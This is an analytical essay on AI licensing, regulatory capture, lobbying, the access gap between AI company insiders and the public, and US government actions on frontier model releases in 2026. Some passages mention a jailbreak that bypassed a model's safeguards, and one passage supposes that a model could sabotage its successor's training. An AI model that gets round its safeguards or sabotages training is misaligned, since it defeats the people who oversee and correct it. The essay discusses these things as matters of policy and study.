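An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to offend it, and one who has just left an AI company may still hold its assumptions. Wei and colleagues report several moves of this kind. Cédric O, a former senior French official who had criticized the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have benefited the company. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

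Neither case proves that the move changed a policy, and the experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in AI. Some expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because almost all credible experts had ties to the industry or wanted to work in it later. A strict ban on such moves would make a licensing body hard to staff, since it needs people who understand how to train and test frontier models, and most of them work at the companies it would license.

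A licensing body would need standards, and AI companies have already written some. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety measures that become stricter as models become more capable. Several companies also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that year. Some experts thought such documents were setting the agenda for regulation.

The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want its own practice written into law because a rule requiring the safety tests it already runs costs it nothing extra, while a new competitor has to start paying for them. The rule may still be a good one, since the leading companies have the most experience with these tests. Officials can limit the damage by specifying what a model must not do and letting each developer choose how to show that its model complies. Outsiders can check for favoritism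 only if they can read the standards, and the White House has not published the framework it used for approvals in 2026.

### Lobbying and elections

AI companies have quickly increased their lobbying from a low level. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million (digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian report based on the *Financial Times*). Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. In the second quarter, Anthropic alone outspent the chip maker Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). In the third quarter, Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major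 AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links the third-quarter increase to the prospect of stricter regulation.

The sums are tiny next to the companies' other expenses. Anthropic spent less than a thousandth as much on lobbying in six months as it spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. This fits Stigler's account, in which influence is cheap compared with what is at stake. But the totals cover everything a company lobbies about, including data centers, and they don't show which side it took on a bill. Industry's share of lobbyists may be more informative. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

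Much more money went into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on a campaign as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. Two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, The Intercept, 2026, summarized in Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). He lost his congressional primary in June.

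AI super PACs had less success in November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost, including the candidate in South Carolina who was their biggest bet of the general election. The super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races by late October, so the results are weak evidence of what a full effort could achieve. Bores's defeat could also make other legislators more cautious, even if super PAC money did not cause it.

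### Was the license meant as a barrier?

Most of the big companies stopped supporting licensing as Congress and the states moved from ideas to bills. We would expect them to have kept supporting it if they had wanted it to shut out competitors.

OpenAI asked for a licensing agency in 2023. A year later it opposed California's SB 1047, which would not have required a license. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, July 2026) described super PACs backed by OpenAI and a16z that were trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them. By Sledge's account, much of the money for the super PAC Leading the Future came from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company, so the spending may not reflect OpenAI's official position. Still, a16z was now on the same side as people from the company that had asked for licenses.

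Microsoft also favored licensing in 2023. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1.

Google's position changed less, since it preferred existing agencies to a new one in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 the next year. According to Axios, Meta had taken no position on licensing by July 2023. It later opposed SB 1047 as well, and in 2025 it set up its own super PACs to fight state AI rules. Meta had released the weights of its leading models, and a license with conditions on what happens after release could have forced it to stop releasing them.

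Anthropic was the exception. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Blumenthal's subcommittee in July 2023 that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, a requirement close to a license. In 2024 he wrote that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's disclosure law, in September 2025, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of the network that opposes Leading the Future. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would do little to keep out small competitors, although a suspicious reader can see Anthropic as a bootlegger, an incumbent that supports rules it can easily afford.

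In 2023, Paul Barrett of NYU's Stern Center told Axios he worried that companies would praise regulation in general and then find something wrong with every actual bill. That describes OpenAI's record fairly well, and better than Andreessen's prediction does. We can't tell from public statements whether OpenAI wanted to look responsible while it expected Congress to do nothing, or changed its mind when the politics changed.

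A more careful version of the barrier story is still plausible, because a company can oppose fifty state laws and still welcome a single federal license that it helped to write. The 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* described the lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture, and warned that success would let companies dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand AI. That label was premature by Wei and colleagues' definition, under which lobbying becomes capture only when it produces a harmful policy. But the companies' motives in 2023 matter less than how a licensing body would work. The body could protect incumbents that never wanted licensing, as Peltzman's examples suggest, or it could become so lenient that its approval means little.

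### Capture without a license

Supporters of licensing can reply that every regulator is captured to some degree, and that the degree depends on how the regulator is designed. They can add that companies still have influence when there is no regulator.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing. It argues that licensing would require a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria, and standards for testing models before release, all of which could take years. The resulting scheme might burden developers with fewer resources, impede useful safety research and give a handful of rich companies more of the market. But according to Stanford HAI's summary of the article, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, many of these concerns also apply to the other three tools. A legislature that replaces licenses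 with audits still has to decide who is competent to audit, and companies can try to influence that decision too.

R Street prefers private governance, in which competing standard-setters, insurers and certifiers police the industry. It argues that a certifier that vouches for unsafe products will lose credibility and customers. Credit rating agencies, one of its examples, are an awkward choice because bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them, and the three largest agencies still dominate the market. Wei and colleagues list the capture of private regulators as a separate channel of influence.

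Companies have also used their influence to prevent regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 articles for 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases. The articles were published between 2023 and 2025 around four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common patterns were claims that regulation is unnecessary or stifles innovation, and breaches or contentious readings of existing laws. They counted the cases these articles described and didn't measure how often the tactics worked. If preventing regulation is the main form of capture in AI, opponents of licensing who favor fewer rules want much the same thing as the companies they distrust.

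The stronger a regulator's powers, the more a company gains by influencing how it uses them, and the greater the damage if the company succeeds. A company that captures a disclosure office gains some relief from paperwork, whereas one that captures a licensing body can have a competitor refused a license, and the state will then stop that competitor from selling its product.

Yandle reports some evidence that institutions matter, including a study that found the Federal Trade Commission was less likely to act against firms based in the districts of congressmen on its oversight committees. He also lists features that economists thought made a difference, such as whether an agency has one head or several commissioners, specializes in a single industry, or competes with other agencies. An AI licensing body would be highly specialized and deal with the same few companies year after year. That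 would help its staff learn the subject, but it would also make them depend on those companies for information and future jobs. Proposed remedies, such as conflict-of-interest rules and independent testing, are meant to prevent this dependence while preserving the staff's expertise.

Groups outside the AI industry would also have reason to influence the licensing body. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including schools, the healthcare industry, lawyers and media companies. These groups could press officials to delay or restrict models that compete with their members. A licensing body that gave in would hold back both AI companies and customers, and it could still describe every refusal as a safety decision.

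## How restricted access divides insiders from everyone else

Even an expert licensing body that no company had captured could concentrate power, because it would decide in what form the public may use the strongest models. Howard (2023) makes this objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a critique of Anderljung and colleagues' case for regulating frontier models. He argues that rules meant to make the models themselves safe would divide insiders with full access from everyone else.

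### From safe services to a fight over access

People can use a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, for nearly anything, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. Careful training can't provide that guarantee, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model for a new purpose. If the law requires a guarantee, regulators can approve only a narrow service built on the model. Howard gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI used to let the public talk to GPT-4 without giving them the model itself.

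People inside the company have far more access to the model than the public does. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on data of their choice. They can also study the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, change its weights directly, and use it for tasks the public service doesn't allow.

If AI became the most powerful technology in history, ambitious people would do almost anything to get full access. Some would use bribery, blackmail or deception to steal the weights, which are easy to copy. Rich companies and governments could train their own models for around $100 million at 2023 prices. Others would rise through the companies that hold the models or the government departments that make the decisions. The licensing board would have the final say over who may build frontier models, making it "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Howard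 expects the people who most want power to win this contest, and fears that only violence could then remove them.

A feedback loop would widen the division. Researchers use AI to improve the data, design and training of the next model. Those with full access to the best model can therefore build its successor faster than anyone else, then use that successor to build the model after it. Competitors fall further behind each time. Howard sees other forces with the same effect, such as Google's ability to turn user data into better products that attract more users.

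The first step of the argument is the weakest. Regulators rarely demand a guarantee of safety; aviation authorities approve aircraft even though some will crash. A licensing body that accepted a small risk could let developers publish the weights of some models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) quotes proposals in Congress under which "frontier models with low risk" could get a license for open release. The argument is stronger for the most dangerous models, because regulators would probably not accept the risk of publishing those.

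Howard's prediction about theft also fits poorly with the rest of his argument. He counts among the privileged anyone who downloads stolen weights from a hidden website, and everyone who gets a copy from them. That could be many people, and then power would not stay concentrated for long. His argument works better if leaks mostly benefit criminals, spies and others willing to break the law, while law-abiding people have only the restricted service. Training a model instead of stealing one has also become much harder since 2023, because the full cost of developing one has risen into the billions. He anticipated this in a footnote, writing that theft would become the only way to compete if companies could no longer afford to train their own models.

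### A market of few models

Howard also cites five harms that the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They expected licensing to leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models.

One harm is shared security flaws. Thousands of apps already ran on GPT-3.5 in 2023, so an attacker who found a weakness in that model could exploit it in all of them. Another harm is uniform decisions. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 30% of the time. If they judge independently, all five will reject her about once in 400 cases. If they all screen applications with the same AI model, and it makes the same mistake each time, all five will reject her 30% of the time.

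Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI companies to social media platforms, because both decide what people can say on their services. When there are fewer companies, each company's decisions affect more of public debate. The opinions a popular chatbot expresses could also influence its millions of users. The fifth harm is regulatory capture, which Narayanan and Kapoor already saw in the lobbying for licenses.

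The risk of shared flaws and uniform decisions depends on how many different models people use, so open weights would not necessarily reduce it. If most companies downloaded the same open-weight model, they would share its flaws too. People adapt open models a great deal, and AI Frontiers counts 160,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, but variants of one model may inherit its weaknesses. Open weights are a better remedy for control over speech and opinion, because users can retrain a model that refuses to discuss a subject or slants its answers.

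### Gatekeeping by private companies

Companies have often restricted access to their models even when no licensing rule required it. In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld the weights of its language model GPT-2. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, American companies were converging on releasing the weights of models behind the frontier and withholding those of their most advanced models. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-OSS two days before it released the stronger GPT-5, whose weights it kept. Meta, long the main American champion of open models, suggested that it might keep its most capable future models closed.

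In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their software, while everyone else had to wait. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This resembles the arrangement Howard described, in which the company has full access and the public gets a narrower service, but here the company made the decision itself, on safety grounds.

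Private gatekeepers also have commercial interests. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could worsen the model's answers, without telling users, when they appeared to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that the company assumed it had the right to make that decision.

Companies may soon restrict access further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described a debate about whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether. Under one proposal, the companies would keep their strongest models internal and sell outsiders products for particular fields, such as mathematics or science. Some insiders would go further and stop training new models.

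### How far ahead the insiders are

Mills's sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* gives a rough estimate of the gap at Anthropic, based on a chart of the company's internal and public models. The best internal model led the best public one by a daily average of about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index from late February to late September 2026. Before progress sped up, Anthropic's models gained roughly 15 points a year, so 5 points is about four months of progress at the old pace, or two months at twice that pace.

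Open-weight models trail the public ones by a few more months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the release of the first public proprietary model with an equal or better score and the publication of an open-weight model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

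The size of the lag depends heavily on the test. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, at its launch in October, the model scored above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on another index. But *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months where the questions were public and by eight to ten months where they were secret. This may be because developers tune their models to questions they can see.

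Open models also seem to be further behind at hacking. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint study by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, found Moonshot's previous model significantly less capable than the latest frontier models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag at six to seven months.

These measurements compare open models with public ones, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Adding Anthropic's internal lead of two to four months puts the best open-weight models, at release, roughly four to six months behind the models the company's own staff can use. That delay is much less severe than the permanent exclusion Howard feared, though a few months can matter a great deal when models improve this quickly.

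Licensing could make the division worse by removing open-weight models from the market. An American license wouldn't stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China, but the proposals that AI Frontiers criticizes would make downloading unlicensed weights a crime. If Americans could lawfully use only American open models, their lag on Raschka's measure would grow from about three months to about six. If the license conditions ruled out open frontier models entirely, the public would have only restricted services. The effect would then depend largely on whether officials could enforce the ban.

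### Does the lead feed on itself?

The evidence that AI speeds up AI research is now fairly strong. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the researchers analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole.

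METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to know what insiders have. The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out information that could help other AI developers go faster.

OpenAI has reported a similar advantage. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, the company's coding team had exclusive access to it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) recounts that the head of the team later called this access "probably our biggest competitive advantage" and said it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

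If the leaders' advantage were growing with each generation, open-weight models should have fallen further behind, but so far they have kept up. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were 95 and 64 days behind in 2026. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside* takes the small lag as a sign that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce", since open-weight developers stay close with less computing power and worse data. If the leaders owe their lead mainly to computing power, publishing their weights would help outsiders less than Howard hoped, because outsiders still couldn't afford to train the next model.

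The gap in capability can grow even when followers stay the same number of days behind. A developer four months behind trails by 5 points when the leaders gain 15 points a year, and by 10 points when they gain 30. Followers may also rely on the leaders' public models. The Decoder reports that a White House science adviser accused Moonshot of "distilling" an Anthropic model, which means training its own model on the other's answers. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped releasing their best models, competitors would lose this help. The narrow services that Howard distrusted may have spread capability more than he expected, and the divide between insiders and outsiders could become much deeper if even those services disappeared.

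Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to grow anyway. Releasing a model publicly requires work on safeguards, legal questions and agreements with cloud providers, and a company could put that effort into its next model instead. A release may also provoke a political reaction if the model threatens many jobs. The revenue from a current model looks small to a company that expects to make far more by reaching superhuman AI first.

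### "We have time"

In 2023, Howard said there was no need to rush into regulation. "We have time", he wrote, citing an analysis in which Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug maker GSK put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 at less than 1%.

Progress has overtaken that forecast. In November 2026, an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's findings as several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. He writes that a simple extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or progress could meet an obstacle.

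The warning in Howard's essay was about a future in which AI became enormously powerful. If progress stalled, he thought unnecessary regulation would be unfortunate but tolerable. Rapid progress makes his worry about insiders more urgent, but it removes his reason for waiting until we know more. He also wrote that no data could show how far AI would go, which is hard to reconcile with relying on a forecast of less than 1%.

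### Using a license to widen access

Supporters of licensing can reply that a government could require companies to share access as a condition of the license. Patel's proposal could serve as that condition. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had suggested a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new model to help develop a better one. Patel would require the company to make the model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. Brinton would likewise let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Patel's and Brinton's rules would both interrupt the feedback loop, because a company could no longer use an unreleased model to build the next one.

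One objection to wider access is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel answers that a company that cannot control a model in public use should not trust it to build a stronger one. He compares doing so to leaving a dog at home with a baby because the dog is too dangerous for the park. His answer is persuasive if the danger comes from the model itself, which could sabotage its successor's training, but less so if the danger comes from users. A model that would help a terrorist make a pathogen could be reasonably safe among vetted employees.

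Patel's rule would also leave part of the division in place, because it would let companies make the public version refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it to catch up. The public would then get the model sooner, but not for AI research, the use that matters most for the feedback loop. The public wouldn't get the weights either. AI Frontiers instead proposes allowing open release by default and, if necessary, requiring outside testing first. That would give more people full access, but nobody could withdraw a published model if testers had missed something.

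Another reply to Howard is that restricted access can be temporary. In a staged release, the developer first gives a model to people who will use it for defense, then releases it more widely once they have had time to prepare. Project Glasswing followed this logic. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, it is better for the software's maintainers to find and fix them before attackers have a similar tool.

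Open-weight models limit how long this head start can last. If they trail by six to seven months at hacking, defenders have about that long to find the flaws, fix them and get users to install the fixes. A fix can also help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

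Someone also has to choose which defenders get early access. A software company on the list gets months to prepare, while a competitor left off it may learn of the same flaws only when it is attacked. A license could require published criteria for the list, a way to appeal, and a date by which access must widen. But it would also give officials influence over who gets access, and they may choose poorly too. When the US government forced Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, about 100 cybersecurity leaders protested that the ban took the model away from defenders while a Chinese model took its place (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*).

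## How approval became political leverage in the United States in 2026

The Fable 5 ban was one of several steps that gave American officials a say over the release of frontier models in 2026, although Congress had passed no licensing law. Critics call the result de facto licensing. The White House replies that companies take part voluntarily and decide for themselves when to release a model.

### A promise not to license

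President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic had warned of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. Agencies had until August 1 to work out the details in a voluntary framework.

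Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a license, but section 5 preserves their powers under other laws. The clause is therefore narrower than the bar on licensing that a White House official later described. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt pressured to join the program couldn't sue to enforce the order's promise that it was voluntary.

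Analysts at the Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to join, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. They also warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal computer systems could attract hackers. When they published the report on July 9, the government had already forced one developer to withdraw its best models.

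### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of vetted organizations. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an export license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign employees in its American offices. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

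The dispute began when Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and told the government. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. He says that the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they turned to export controls only after the company refused.

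Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, and that if such a finding justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that in the one case where Fable had written code to exploit a flaw, every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, found both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

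Officials publicly disagreed about what would end the ban. InfoQ (2026) quotes Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that another official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Anthropic could not meet that condition by fixing a jailbreak.

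The legal basis was also new, because no earlier "is-informed" letter had covered every foreigner in the world. Commerce often sends companies these letters, which impose a license requirement immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department doesn't publish them and has mostly used them to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

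Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two other changes. Commerce treated the model itself as a controlled technology, where an earlier rule had covered only weights, and treated using the model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked the power to control it.

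Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, still finds the legal theory plausible. He thinks a control on the weights alone would have been legally stronger. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so such a control would mainly have shut out foreign employees, perhaps including the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. One customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

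The ban ended in two stages. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Fable stayed offline until he lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a significant amount of computing power. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. But under a licensing law, a company would normally know the conditions in advance, whereas Anthropic was working them out with officials while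 its best product was off the market.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

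OpenAI confirmed the request on June 26. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it announced a limited preview and said it had told the government which partners were taking part. There were about 20, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI did not want such arrangements to become "the long-term default", because they kept the best tools from ordinary users and people defending computer systems.

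CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and the company announced that night that it would release GPT-5.6 on July 9. The preview had lasted 13 days. A White House official disputed this account in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

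This described the law correctly for OpenAI, which could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but not for Anthropic. Between June 12 and June 30, Anthropic needed a license to let foreigners use its models, and in practice it couldn't offer them to Americans without one either.

### Partner lists and a secret framework

The government was also gaining influence over who could use a model first. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a July 17 CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI had run a similar program called Daybreak. According to CNBC's sources, the administration was now using a program called Gold Eagle to dictate which organizations got access. The White House said participation was voluntary.

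The June order already provided for officials and developers to choose partners together, so the dispute is over who makes the final decision. Anthropic's account partly supports CNBC's sources. The company wrote that it had restored Mythos 5 to some American organizations after the government approved this on June 26, and was still coordinating with officials about the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

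Agencies completed the framework around August 1, as the order required. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported two days later that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train models to pass published hacking tests, and attackers might learn something from them too. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish the procedure, including who makes each decision, how long it may take, and whether a developer can appeal.

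Officials showed the framework to selected technology companies in August but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right sent a letter asking the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the groups, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy entrenches the largest companies. Secret rules add to a small developer's uncertainty about approval, which can already deter investors.

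The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House had apparently not released it by early December.

### The accord and the task force

On September 29, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

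Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. After a meeting with the task force, the six companies agreed to deadlines, which the White House published on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

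The deadline for hiring auditors thus falls a month before the one for the standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Still, the companies are moving faster than state law requires, since Illinois's audit requirement doesn't take effect until 2028.

A company that misses one of these deadlines breaks no law, but it disappoints an administration that has already shown it can take a model off the market. The deadlines are therefore less voluntary than the White House suggests.

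### Why a voluntary request can bind

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that delaying a new model's release by two weeks would cost a developer $100 million and a ban after release would cost it $1 billion. A developer that cares only about money should agree to wait if it thinks refusing carries more than a one-in-ten chance of a ban. In general, it should agree whenever p is greater than C/L, where p is the chance that refusal leads to a ban, C is the cost of waiting, and L is the cost of a ban.

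Officials do not have to threaten anyone for approval to give them leverage, and they may not intend a threat. The developer only has to know that the government has other powers and might use them. Before June 12, most companies would probably have put the chance of that close to zero, since nobody had used export controls this way. Two weeks later, OpenAI had seen them used against Anthropic and had reason to put the chance higher.

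The office making a request doesn't need the power to issue orders itself. The Commerce Department issued the order against Anthropic, while the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy approached OpenAI. But all three answer to the same president, so a company that wants to stay on good terms with one would be unwise to disregard the others.

A threat is more credible when it is easy to carry out. Commerce can send an is-informed letter within days, without holding a hearing or publishing its reasons. A developer can sue, but a judgment that takes a year comes too late for a model that will be outdated in six months. Even if the developer wins, it will have to deal with the same officials about its next model. Large companies also deal with the government over contracts, permits and export licenses for other products.

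The two cases of June 2026 fit this explanation. If Sacks is right, Anthropic turned down a request and Commerce imposed a ban. OpenAI accepted a request and released its model 13 days later than it might have. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Yet OpenAI also wrote that a limited preview was the "strongest path to broader availability". The law already allowed OpenAI to release the model broadly, so this statement makes sense mainly if the company feared that doing so would lead to something worse.

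OpenAI may also have had innocent reasons, such as sharing some of the government's concerns or valuing its help with testing. It had tested GPT-5.6 for weeks itself and said that benchmarks could not capture every way someone might misuse the model. We can't infer from two cases how companies would respond to a request from an administration that had never banned a model.

### Four ways to read the episode

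In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has the functions of a licensing body without a law behind it, because it sets the standards, decides who gets early access, and influences when the public can use a model. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he worries that a president can use this power in secret, especially a president with a record of punishing his opponents.

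Conner's most alarming examples are hypothetical. The administration could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. It could hold up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model may say. There is no evidence that officials have done any of these things. Commerce did require Anthropic to get a license, OpenAI limited a release at the government's request, and the White House has kept its framework secret. If officials did favor a political ally, outsiders might not find out, because nobody has to publish the list of trusted partners or the reasons for choosing them.

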